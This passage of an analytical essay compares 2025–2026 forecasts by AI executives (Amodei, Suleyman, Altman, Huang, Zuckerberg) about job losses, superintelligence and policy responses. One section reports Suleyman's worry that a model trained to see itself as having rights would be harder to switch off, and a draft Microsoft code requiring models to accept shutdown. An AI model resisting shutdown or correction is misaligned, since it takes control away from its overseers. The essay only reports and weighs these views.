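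In June, Amodei left out everything that could later be checked, including the loss of half of entry-level jobs, the five-year timeline, and unemployment of 10–20%. His argument is the same, so this is mostly a change of emphasis, but leaving out the figures is a retreat from a forecast to a warning. 凤凰网 relays Business Insider's explanation that AI executives had softened their tone because their companies were preparing to go public. Amodei rejects the idea that AI needs better marketing, and writes that people worry about it because the risks are real.

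Amodei's company, Anthropic, soon gave figures itself. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic described how the US job market might change under three levels of disruption. The one-in-five loss would take four years. If one white-collar job in five is entry-level, that would be twice the loss Amodei forecast in 2025, though Anthropic's scenario is a possibility, not a forecast. In late November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) again reported Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs.

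It isn't clear when the five years begin. They end in 2030 if counted from the first warning, in 2025, but in late 2031 if counted from Puri's article. Amodei wrote "1–5 years" again in January 2026 without giving a starting date, and if each repetition resets the deadline, the deadline will never pass.

His proposals have changed more than his predictions. In his January essay he mostly discussed what companies and rich people could do. AI companies could steer customers towards using AI to produce more rather than to cut staff, although he admitted the market would demand both. Employers could move people to other posts and, in a much richer world, might keep paying them long after their work had stopped being worth anything. He also wanted progressive taxation, and warned other billionaires that if they didn't support a well-designed tax they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". Kahn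 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought these remedies were a better reason to read the essay than its warnings.

By June Amodei had a programme for governments, accompanied by a policy framework from Anthropic. Some measures would slow job losses. Wage insurance, for example, would pay workers the difference if they had to take a lower-paid job, and employers who avoided layoffs would get a tax break. He accepts that such policies make an economy less efficient but thinks the gains from AI would cover the cost. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would have governments pay a large part of the workforce a basic income, perhaps funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. These proposals are much more concrete than Hassabis's suggestions about sovereign wealth funds, but Amodei doesn't say how high the taxes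 or payments would be.

### Suleyman's eighteen months

In a February 2026 interview with the Financial Times, Suleyman predicted that AI would reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", as The Decoder quoted him in *Microsoft AI CEO*. His examples of white-collar work at a computer were the jobs of a lawyer, an accountant, a project manager and a marketing person. He expected AI to have "fully automated" most of these tasks in 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027.

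Although he said "tasks" twice, news reports soon dropped the word. Fortune (2026) quoted him accurately but summed up his timeline as 18 months until law and business graduates were "out of luck".

Suleyman objected to this reading in June on The Verge's podcast Decoder, in the episode *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*. The host, Nilay Patel, read out the February forecast, took it to mean that lawyers and accountants would have no jobs in a year, and asked whether that was still the timeline. "I said tasks. So that does not mean jobs", Suleyman answered. He said that labour economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and that automating some of them can give a person more time for judgement and creative work. He added that it could even make people busier, as email did.

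Patel still objected that the original sentence was about white-collar work and named whole occupations. Suleyman has the better argument about the wording, and he had distinguished tasks from jobs before anyone accused him of confusing them. In a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he discussed human-level AI on most knowledge tasks as close at hand, and structural unemployment as a matter for 2050.

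But he also narrowed the range of tasks. In February he was talking about most or all of what professionals do. In June his examples were sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a slide presentation, and he described the work that AI would take over as "rote" and "menial". A lawyer would benefit from no longer having to write emails, but if most of a lawyer's tasks were "fully automated", the job would be very different or fewer lawyers would share the remaining work.

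Suleyman didn't withdraw the date. Patel asked about it twice, and both times he replied about the meaning of the word. He later volunteered that people could "quibble over the timelines", whether a few years, a decade or twenty years, but that AI would automate more and more "tasks, jobs, roles". So he expects whole jobs to go eventually, but declines to say when. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* makes the clarification sound like a bigger reversal than it was, and The Verge's headline that superintelligence won't take your job is more reassuring than anything Suleyman said. He told Patel that his views had not changed in six months.

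His reasons are close to Amodei's. He says AI improves log-linearly, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly the same number of points on a test. He says developers have increased the computing power behind AI about a trillionfold in 15 years, and he expects another thousandfold increase in the next three. At the past rate, that increase would take nearly four years.

Patel, who trained as a lawyer, objected that a computer can test code by running it but has no comparable way to check a legal brief, where a mistake can have serious consequences. Suleyman replied that good code also takes judgement. He added that conversation has no automatic check either, yet chatbots had reached human level at it by learning from how people use them. Asked how he measured that, he said his AI assistant's daily briefing was better than his chief of staff could produce. He also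 pointed to the many millions of people who turn to chatbots for advice and emotional support.

This is weak evidence for a forecast about accountants and lawyers, because a briefing summarises what others have already written and its reader can usually tell if something important is missing. Popularity is no better as evidence, since people who would never let a free chatbot file their accounts may still ask it for advice.

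Suleyman's phrase "fully automated" is also ambiguous. If he meant only that AI would be able to do most of these tasks by August 2027, his forecast was a bit less ambitious than Amodei's powerful AI, on much the same schedule. If he meant that firms would have handed the tasks over to AI by then, he allowed them almost no time to adopt it, whereas Amodei, who expects stronger technology just as soon, allows up to five years. The first reading is more plausible and makes the forecast much less startling.

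### Fast automation with limits

Suleyman also runs a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which Microsoft announced in November 2025, shortly after a new contract with OpenAI left it free to pursue superintelligence on its own. "Humans matter more than AI", he wrote at the time, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). He rejected talk of a race to AGI and thought his team would need a year or two to produce models that could compete with the best. He told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft would still innovate quickly, but that a humanist superintelligence would always require some caution.

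The idea has two parts. The first is that technology should make people healthier, smarter and happier, and that people will be right to reject superintelligence if it fails to do so. Suleyman contrasts this goal with those of colleagues in the field who prioritise scientific discovery or spreading intelligence through the galaxy. His favourite example is medicine, and in June he announced that Microsoft would train a health model with the Mayo Clinic, using the clinic's patient records.

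Suleyman also wants to limit what kind of AI is built. He wants "controllable, contained, accountable, aligned tools", and would give up some capability to get them. In a December 2025 Bloomberg interview, reposted by Movistar Plus+ (2025), he said it was very uncertain how anyone would contain a superintelligence. He told Decoder that after centuries of inventing whatever it could, humanity would now have to think carefully about what it should invent.

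Suleyman's view of how near superintelligence is depends on how he defines it. He described it to Bloomberg as a system that could learn any new task and outperform all humans combined at every task, which he called a very high bar. In June he described it as one that dramatically exceeds people at many tasks and discovers new knowledge by itself, and he thought this was "just around the corner". He thinks the singularity, in which a superintelligence improves itself without limit, is decades away, whereas Amodei thinks AI may be building its own successors within a year or two. Although the two men agree fairly closely about office work over the next few years, they agree on very little about what comes after.

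Since September 2026, Suleyman has spoken more about control than about work. According to *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026), he attacked Anthropic that month for training its Claude models in a way that he said could make AI impossible to control. He objects to the constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training, in which the company speculates about whether Claude has feelings and interests. Suleyman is sure that Claude has none, and he fears that a model that learns to think of itself as a being with rights will be harder to switch off.

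The following day he returned to Decoder for an episode The Verge published as *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, with a link to Microsoft's new Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The code is the most specific version of his limits so far. THE Journal reported that month, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. In November Microsoft's magazine, The Humanist Review, published *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari about whether much greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to understand.

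These limits would do little to protect the jobs of the accountants and project managers in Suleyman's February forecast. A model that obeys every instruction and shuts down on request can still do their work, and an employer may trust it with more of that work because it is obedient. Suleyman has said he wants to avoid "ridiculous amounts of instability" during the transition and that rules should introduce some friction, but he has not proposed anything like Amodei's wage insurance. The limits might incidentally protect some jobs, since companies would have to employ people who can understand what an AI system is doing and stop it, if the rules always require this. The number of people needed would depend on how many systems one person can watch.

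## Altman: rapid technical change that people can absorb

Altman and Amodei expect AI to develop at about the same pace, but Altman long sounded much calmer about what living through it would be like. He stated that view most fully in *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay he published on his personal blog in June 2025. He wrote that the takeoff had started and superintelligence was close, and predicted that living through it would probably "feel impressive but manageable".

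### Why the singularity might feel gentle

Altman first observes that people quickly get used to wonders. Soon after AI amazes them by writing a beautiful paragraph, they ask when it will write a beautiful novel. Once it can diagnose diseases and write small programs, they ask when it will develop cures and create whole companies. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes", he writes, meaning the minimum that everybody expects.

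Altman says exponential growth "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If AI's ability doubles every year, the coming year always brings about as much improvement as all the earlier years put together, so the growth ahead looks as steep to people in 2025 as it did to people in 2020. Altman asks readers to compare how something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like.

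He also thinks people can adapt to "almost anything". He says workers found new jobs after the industrial revolution, and that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. He argues that people will keep one advantage over AI because they care about other people and don't care much about machines. He also expects the world to get richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never have afforded before. He doesn't expect a new social contract all at once, but thinks gradual changes will add up to a big one over a few decades.

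Altman uses "gentle" to describe how the change will feel, and he never suggests that it will be small. He concedes that there will be "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", and that the 2030s will probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before", even if people still love their families and swim in lakes. AI already helps to build better AI, and he imagines researchers doing a decade's worth of research in a year, "or a month". He also thinks robots may build more robots. A small flaw in a system that hundreds of millions of people use could do a lot of harm, and he wants developers to solve alignment (getting AI to act on what people really want over the long term) before they spread superintelligence widely.

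### Does "normal so far" mean "manageable"?

Altman argues that the years after 2025 will feel manageable, since the years up to then felt fairly normal. This assumes that the speed of change will stay within what people can adapt to, which exponential growth doesn't guarantee.

Suppose AI can do 1% of the work in an economy and that share doubles every year. In the first year AI takes on another 1%, which hardly anybody notices. In the sixth year its share goes from 32% to 64%, so it takes over about a third of all work in a single year, even though the growth rate hasn't changed. Someone who generalised from the first few years would get the growth rate right but badly underestimate how disruptive the later years would be for people living through them.

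The growth rate may not stay the same, either. Altman's most dramatic suggestion, a decade of research in a month, would be 120 times the normal speed. The world would then do as much research as it did between 2020 and 2025 in about two weeks, which is too short for people to retrain for a new career or elect a new government. His comparison with 2020 is reassuring only if research doesn't speed up that much.

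In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to Altman's essay almost line by line. He is grateful that Altman published it but thinks it makes the future sound much safer than it is. He argues that if the takeoff has started, 2025 looks normal only because the disruption will come later, when superintelligence is built: "What makes the world look weird is actually building it." He also questions whether people have got used to AI at all, since most seem to cope by ignoring what it can do.

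Mowshowitz's most serious objection is that people cannot adapt to everything. Some changes would kill them or take away the resources they need to survive, and nobody can adapt enough to compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are. Like Amodei, he argues that AI would also do the new jobs that appear. He compares this to chess, where a person working with a computer could for a time beat a computer alone, until the person no longer added anything. In his essay, Altman offers only the hope that people will go on preferring people.

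Mowshowitz also thinks the essay sets a very low bar for normal life. People loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE, so predicting that people will still do so in the 2030s is little more than predicting that they will be alive.

Altman also didn't name any of the new policies he promised. Mowshowitz sympathetically suggests that the world isn't rich enough for them yet, and that anyone who spells out painful trade-offs too early invites attack. But he doubts that the less fortunate could enforce a social contract in a world with superintelligence. They might have to rely on the rich, who he thinks would probably be generous.

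Ten months after the essay, OpenAI's 13-page paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" called for rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the workday, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune in April.

Altman's later predictions make it harder to see how governments would pay. In March, Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", and in December he again said that it might fall while ordinary people lived much better. He presumably means GDP in dollars, since real GDP growth figures already adjust for falling prices.

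Falling prices are good for people without debts, but they can hurt people with debts if wages fall too. Suppose wages and prices both halve. A worker who used to take home $4,000 a month and pay $1,000 of it on a mortgage now takes home $2,000 and still pays $1,000. The remaining $1,000 buys what $2,000 used to buy, a third less than the $3,000 the worker had left before. A government with old debts would have the same problem just when it needed money for a new social contract.

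### The case for inertia

Altman himself developed the best reply to Mowshowitz in 2026. People have to adapt only to the part of research that reaches their lives, and that part has to pass through contracts, budgets and habits, which change at human speed.

Altman made this case to the podcaster David Senra in August. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he thought it would upend the software industry immediately, according to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview. It didn't, because the economy has enormous inertia. People kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He called this inertia a good feature because it makes the transition slower and smoother, though it also meant everyone in the industry had been too optimistic about timing.

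Altman's best example of how slowly people adopt new tools is himself. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026) recounts that he still opens his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list much as he has for twenty years, even though he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and knows it should have changed how he uses a computer. If the head of OpenAI still works this way, a company in another industry, such as insurance, probably won't change its habits in a month.

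This is a good answer when people can choose whether to adopt something, but some changes happen whether or not anybody adopts them. Even when people can choose, Amodei's point about start-ups applies, since a new firm has no old habits to protect.

One example is encryption, which Altman discussed on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) on 6 December 2026. OpenAI and seven other companies had just called for a faster switch to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, Altman expected AI models that are very good at mathematics to find serious weaknesses in current encryption. He saw no immediate crisis, but thought the switch would be difficult and people should start it urgently.

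The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz pointed out that today's encryption hasn't been proved unbreakable; people just haven't been smart enough to break it. If an AI system could break it in days while banks and governments needed years to replace their systems, the danger would come from how slowly institutions change. Altman described the general problem as a mismatch between machine time and human time.

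### "Just off"

In May 2026 Altman told a Commonwealth Bank conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He called this "an area where my intuitions were just off", according to CTV News, which cited The Australian. He was grateful to have been wrong and thought he now understood better why it hadn't happened. He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that he said some AI companies, including OpenAI, talked about.

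This shows that his private expectations had been closer to Amodei's than the tone of his essay suggested. He had hinted at this before. In July 2025, a month after the essay, Fortune (2025) quoted him saying "No one knows what happens next" about jobs, although he expected new kinds of work to replace the old, as in "most of history". Early in 2026 he called the world "not prepared" and the pace of development "stressful and anxiety-inducing", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. In March he still predicted a "painful adjustment" over the next few years, though he had said in December that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer".

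Altman's admission in Sydney was about timing. He had expected more losses "by now", but their absence so far is little evidence of whether they will come later. His remarks there and to Senra show that by the summer he thought the industry had been roughly right about the technology and wrong about how soon society would respond to it.

In his June 2025 essay, Altman expected things to go well because society "adapts quickly", but by August 2026 he was saying that they had gone smoothly because people and companies change slowly. The later explanation undercuts part of the essay, even though both point to a gentle outcome. If most people have hardly changed how they work, the calm of the past few years is poor evidence that they can cope with rapid change, because they haven't yet had to.

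Inertia could also end suddenly. Altman told Senra that AI was still waiting for its "iPhone moment". He thought all the technical parts existed, but nobody had designed the product that would make it feel impossible to go back to the old way of using a computer. He wants OpenAI to offer people a single point of entry to AI that understands the context of their work. If it succeeds, several years of postponed change could arrive together, and OpenAI would have removed the inertia that Altman credits with making the transition smooth.

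### From industrial revolution to renaissance

In the essay, Altman used the industrial revolution as an example of people adapting well. Fifteen months later he used it as a warning, telling the United Nations on 23 September 2026 that AI could be "more like a new Renaissance of creativity and discovery" or like "a new Industrial Revolution of upheaval and disarray". He presented this as a choice and called for international cooperation and standards.

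At Amazon's conference on 1 December, Altman said AI was fuelling a "new renaissance" and predicted that AI progress would keep accelerating through 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Moore took a less cheerful message from the same appearance, that people might not be ready for what comes next.

Five days later, on the a16z podcast, Altman explained the comparison. He thought the coming change would feel more like the Renaissance than the industrial revolution. The industrial revolution made people richer, he said, but long shifts of mindless factory work left many feeling less human. In the Renaissance, people combined old ideas with new ones, many fields opened up at once, and people came to believe they were capable of more.

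It isn't clear how firmly Altman predicts this. One Chinese translation of his remark includes "if all goes well", but the other, in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), has no such condition.

Altman's comparison to the Renaissance is compatible with Hassabis's to the industrial revolution, since Altman is describing how the change will feel and Hassabis how large and fast it will be. Early in 2026, Hassabis also told Fortune that abundance would lead to a "kind of new renaissance" after a shakeout.

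The comparison has a serious historical problem, though, because the Renaissance did very little for ordinary people's living standards, as Koopman (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*. An English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475. The great improvement, including the fall in child deaths that Hassabis also cites, came with industrialization. Koopman runs the Abundance Institute and opposes the regulation Altman was asking for. He thinks it would entrench companies like OpenAI and bring back a world of princes and patrons.

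Altman could reply that he meant experience, not wages, but then it matters whose experience. Koopman notes that only a handful of people saw Michelangelo's David before the nineteenth century. Most Europeans during the Renaissance worked the land. A second Renaissance like that would thrill a few gifted people and their patrons, while everyone else's lives would change little.

Altman wants a renaissance for everybody, and he has one good reason to think AI could help bring it about. He told a16z that a child, or an 85-year-old who has never used AI, will soon be doing something impressive with ChatGPT's voice mode. Earlier technologies couldn't teach people how to use them. This difference may be the best support for his belief that people will adapt, since a tool that teaches its users should shorten retraining.

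It does less for their incomes, because customers won't pay much for something they could easily do themselves. Altman answers that many people will start businesses. He told Senra that the largest wave of small-business creation in history was coming, now that starting a company no longer takes privilege, luck and resources. In a July interview covered by 茄子 (2026) in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, he also said that the four-hour working week had never arrived and that people would be even busier in a world with superintelligence.

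### The eve of the singularity

凤凰网 quotes Altman as saying on the a16z podcast, "We are on the eve of the singularity". He uses the word "singularity" too loosely for this to indicate a date. More than four months earlier, in the July interview, he had said that humanity was already in the singularity.

凤凰网's introduction also credits Altman with saying that history is no longer a reliable guide, but in the dialogue that follows, one of the hosts says this. Altman had just said that the oddest part of living through this period was how strange time had come to feel. He made a similar point elsewhere in the conversation, saying that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and people in 2020 could still roughly predict 2025, but that he now cannot say with any confidence what will happen in 2029.

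This is hard to reconcile with his essay, in which he recalled 2020 in almost the opposite way. He argued there that the AI of 2025 would have sounded crazy to people in 2020, and that they had coped anyway. If people couldn't foresee 2025 from 2020, then failing to foresee 2029 is nothing new.

His better evidence for the acceleration comes from mathematics. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and Altman told the magazine that he hadn't expected it so soon. In December he said that hardly any experts in AI or mathematics had foreseen at the start of the year what models could do by its end. He expects large advances in biology and medicine next, but has no strong intuition about how much the need for physical experiments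 will slow them.

The claim that wonders become routine has held up better than the rest of Altman's 2025 forecast. Altman told a16z that people were already calling the year's mathematical results something one would naturally expect of a model. In September he had predicted that within a decade people would expect AI everywhere and talk about it less (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Altman Says the Use of AI is 'Non-Negotiable'*, citing CNBC).

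In July 2026, Altman still described an exponential with no single tipping point, but he added the large qualification that humanity was in a decisive period in which the curve could go in very different directions. The essay had described "one smooth curve" without raising that possibility.

Altman still expects AI to create enormous wealth, but he no longer presents that wealth as sufficient compensation. He told a16z that the industry had in effect been asking people to give up their freedom and their say over the future in exchange for material abundance. He said this sounded like an invitation to become a happy pet, and called it both the wrong direction for AI and a failure of communication.

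His confidence that the change will be manageable has weakened most. On the same podcast he said that he wasn't very confident people would be fine if the labs started full recursive self-improvement now. He calls himself an accelerationist by nature, but he had regretfully come to favour a shared limit on how far models may exceed human intelligence. In June 2025 he had assumed that change would stay within what people can absorb, but eighteen months later he wanted the labs to agree on a way to keep it there.

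## Huang and Zuckerberg: AI as a tool that creates more work

By May 2026 Altman no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse". Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg go further and predict that AI will give people more to do. Huang thinks there is almost no limit to the work people want done. Zuckerberg thinks the outcome depends on whether companies build AI for individuals or for employers.

In August 2025, Huang told Fox Business that "we are going to be busier in the future than now", because people who finish their work faster can pursue more ideas, according to Quartz's *What AI's biggest leaders have to say about the future of AI*. He also hoped for a four-day week. By July 2026 he was dismissing the idea that AI would destroy half of American jobs as "complete nonsense", in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). The claim he rejected is much larger than Amodei's, which covers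 half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs.

### The purpose of a job

Huang explained his argument in full to the CNBC presenter Becky Quick in May 2026, in a conversation transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026). He argues that a job has a purpose, which the worker serves by performing many tasks. AI automates the tasks, but the purpose remains, so the job changes without ending. A software engineer's purpose is to solve problems and invent things, and writing code is only one way of doing that. Huang joked that his father hadn't sent him to America at the age of nine to type. He said that he now spends his whole day typing and talking, and that he works harder than ever even though AI does both superhumanly well.

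He allows that some jobs "are just basically the task", such as answering the phone at a restaurant, though he thinks the person who did that could look after the diners instead. He expects some jobs to disappear, many new ones to appear and every job to change. He also expects graduates who are experts with AI to get jobs ahead of those who aren't.

The distinction between task and purpose explains why a job can survive the automation of its main task, but it doesn't show how many people are needed to fulfil that purpose. If AI halves the time it takes to diagnose a patient, a hospital can diagnose twice as many patients or employ half as many doctors. The employer also helps define a job's purpose. A call centre worker may see it as helping people, while the company may only want the calls answered.

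Huang's main evidence that employers will choose to do more is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Huang says AI now reads scans better than any person can, but he thinks Hinton was wrong about what this would do to the job. He says faster reading let hospitals scan and admit more patients, so radiology departments made more money and hired more radiologists. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, they would now have too few radiologists.

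The employment figures support part of this. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a study that found the number of practising radiologists grew by about 12% from 2010 to 2022. Radiologists were still working when Hinton's five-year deadline passed in 2021, and he has since said that he spoke too broadly.

But the figures don't show that AI caused the growth. Six of the twelve years came before Hinton's forecast. The growth was about 1% a year, only slightly faster than US population growth, and an ageing population's need for more scans could have produced it without AI. A second study projects that the workforce will grow by another 26–40% by 2055, depending on whether training places keep increasing. The supply of radiologists therefore depends heavily on decisions about training, which take years to have an effect.

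Radiology is also a favourable example for Huang. Radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures, so they still have plenty to do when software reads the scans. Someone also has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. A junior copywriter who spends most of the day drafting has much less other work to do when software writes the drafts.

### A trillion lines of code

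Huang's argument therefore also depends on demand growing. At an event for start-up founders in July, he said companies have such a large "backlog of ideas" that they would respond to automated programming by hiring more engineers and attempting more. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that he had criticized predictions of an AI apocalypse for assuming that demand for code is fixed at a billion lines a day, when in his view the world needs a trillion.

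This is the Jevons effect again, and it protects jobs only if demand grows at least as fast as output per worker. His two figures imply that demand could grow a thousandfold. The world would then need ten times as many engineers if AI let each one produce a hundred times as much code, but only a tenth as many if each produced ten thousand times as much.

Huang told Quick he would concede that automation would leave more and more people unemployed if they would never want more work done than they do today. He thinks they will obviously want more, given how much suffering there is to relieve and how many things people still want to create.

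Amodei also accepts that the amount of work isn't fixed, but he and Huang disagree about whether people will do the additional work. Unlimited ambition guarantees unlimited work, though not necessarily for people. If a company has a thousand new ideas and AI can carry out all of them for less than it would cost to pay staff, the company will buy more computing. Huang's prediction matches the second stage of Amodei's story about farming, but Amodei expects a third, in which machines do nearly everything.

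### Jobs in building AI

Some of the new work already exists. AI needs chip and computer plants, data centres and a better power grid, and Huang told Quick that building in the US had created hundreds of thousands of jobs "for the next four or five years". He had earlier estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years, according to Fortune. In September he again predicted that AI would add jobs on this scale, some of them in the skilled trades (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*).

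Zuckerberg makes the same point about a shortage of carpenters and electricians. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an 'abundance of jobs'* (Fore, 2026), Meta has put $115 million into an academy that gives data-centre technicians five weeks of free training and guarantees graduates a job at one of the company's sites.

Half a million jobs is only about 0.3% of the US workforce. If Amodei's forecast for entry-level office work means the loss of 5% of all jobs, as in the rough calculation earlier, the new jobs would replace about one in seventeen of those lost. Many of them will also end when construction does, as Huang's own "four or five years" suggests, because building a data centre takes far more people than running one. His forecast for the whole economy therefore depends on what every other company does with AI.

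### Layoffs before AI was useful

In late May 2026, Huang told Channel NewsAsia that it was "just too lazy" for chief executives to connect AI to job losses. He said AI had become productive and useful only six months earlier, and asked how companies could have been laying people off because of it two years earlier. CTV News reported that he thought the executives had made the connection to "sound smart".

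This is a good argument about the layoffs of 2024, because software can't have taken over work it couldn't yet do. But AI can lead to layoffs before it can do the work, if managers cut staff because they expect it to work soon or want to spend the money on data centres. Huang's dates also don't rule out AI as a cause of any layoffs after about November 2025.

Huang's argument doesn't help much in predicting what comes next. If AI has been useful for only six months, several years of healthy employment before that don't show how useful AI affects jobs. If he dismisses the early layoffs because AI wasn't useful yet, he can't also count the early hiring as evidence that useful AI creates jobs. This objection may not apply to radiology, because software that reads scans is narrower and older than the AI agents he had in mind.

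### AGI that still needs a boss

Huang is confident about jobs even though he has high expectations of AI. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." The claim was more modest than it sounds, because they were discussing whether an AI system could run a company worth a billion dollars. Huang thought it possible because "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever", as quoted in *From Jensen Huang*, a set of notes on the episode. The company apparently wouldn't have to last. Hassabis would not call that AGI, because his standard is a machine that could have discovered general relativity.

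According to Fortune (2026), Huang reminded worried workers in the same interview that the purpose of their job and the tools they use for it "are related, not the same". In his view, then, AGI could already exist without threatening most jobs.

Six months later he told the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the world could achieve AGI within the next few years and that elements of it had effectively arrived, according to IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026). Either he had adopted a stricter definition of AGI since March or he uses the term loosely. He added that in two years' time no company would be able to connect to an AI service, "just sit back" and watch its productivity rise. It would still have to give the AI a purpose, context and the relevant information.

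His labour forecast relies heavily on this belief. Even if he is right, one person might be able to give a purpose to a thousand AI agents that then each work alone for weeks, as the powerful AI Amodei describes would. People would still be in charge, but a company might need very few of them. Huang's forecast holds only if directing AI remains a lot of work, or if the number of tasks worth giving it grows as fast as the number one person can direct.

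Huang described AI to Quick as "computers and software" that people understand and keep making better. He said that a researcher can now explore in a day an idea that used to take months, and he took this as a reason for people to be about a hundred times more ambitious. Amodei would take the same speedup as a sign that AI is getting closer to recursive self-improvement, which played no part in Huang's argument.

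### Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg began his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, by reporting that Meta had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". His main interest was how people would use it. Others in the industry, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He wrote that Meta would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence to pursue their own goals, ideally through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He thought the rest of the decade would determine whether superintelligence became a tool for personal empowerment or "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society".

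Zuckerberg named no companies, and the contrast isn't entirely fair to Amodei, who predicts widespread automation but wants to prevent lasting job loss. Zuckerberg thought companies could choose whether to use AI to replace people.

Zuckerberg turned this into a forecast about jobs in a June 2026 interview with the magazine Complex. According to 凤凰网, he said there should in theory be more jobs in the future if companies concentrate on making people more productive faster than they automate. *Mark Zuckerberg on AI's Job Impact, Government Regulation* (2026), a summary of the interview, includes the same condition.

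Taken literally, that condition isn't enough, because higher productivity makes it harder to keep everybody employed unless customers buy much more. Suppose a company of 100 people produces 100 units of work. AI takes over 20% of the work and makes the staff 50% more productive at the rest, so productivity has risen faster than automation. The company now needs only 53 people to produce the same 100 units. To keep all 100 busy, it would have to sell nearly 190.

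Zuckerberg gave a better version of the argument on 10 August in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He compares automation with the growth of individuals' capabilities, and argues that people will gain the ability to do many new things before their current jobs change. A bookkeeper might learn from an AI tutor how to design and sell furniture a year before the employer automates the bookkeeping. Zuckerberg assumes there will be demand for the new work because people have an "infinite demand for new experiences". He expects one-person product studios, designers of virtual worlds, and "personal biologists" who work out treatments for individual patients. Companies may shrink, he writes, but there will be more of them. If the average company had a tenth of the staff, keeping the same number of jobs would take ten times as many companies.

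Zuckerberg writes that recent statistics suggest capabilities could match or outpace automation, but he doesn't identify the statistics. He expects people to have "a much harder transition" if the labs that focus on automating knowledge work take the lead. His optimism therefore depends partly on Meta's success. In *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff With AI*, Tangermann (2026) thought Zuckerberg had little to show for his AI efforts so far. If Meta doesn't catch up, Zuckerberg's own reasoning leads to a forecast closer to Amodei's.

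The line between empowering people and automating jobs is also much less clear than he suggests. In one of his thought experiments, everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, and justice becomes fairer because rich litigants lose their advantage. This might well be true, but he doesn't discuss what happens to human lawyers. An AI assistant that does a family's taxes empowers the family and automates some of an accountant's work. The same is true of the tutor with a PhD in every subject. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment".

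Zuckerberg's most interesting argument that people will still have jobs is that computing power will always be finite. He reasons that if AI can invent extremely valuable things, it would be a waste to use it on work that people already do. This is the argument from comparative advantage, which works only if computing stays expensive. But later in the same essay, he warns that a self-improving AI might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. In the earlier example of the difficult phone call, a hundredfold fall in the cost of computing cut what a person could earn from $20 to 20 cents.

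He also plans to auction extra computing power so that it goes to the uses people collectively find most valuable. But an auction gives it to the highest bidder, which could be a company that wants to automate its call centre rather than an inventor.

### Meta's layoffs

Meta itself told staff on 23 April 2026 that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce, on 20 May and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled (Ruwitch, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, 2026). Meta said the cuts would help it run more efficiently and offset its other investments, which Bloomberg identified as heavy spending on AI (*Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs*, 2026). Two days before the layoffs, Meta announced that it was moving another 7,000 people into AI work, in a "flatter" structure with "smaller teams" (Bloomberg, *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts*, 2026).

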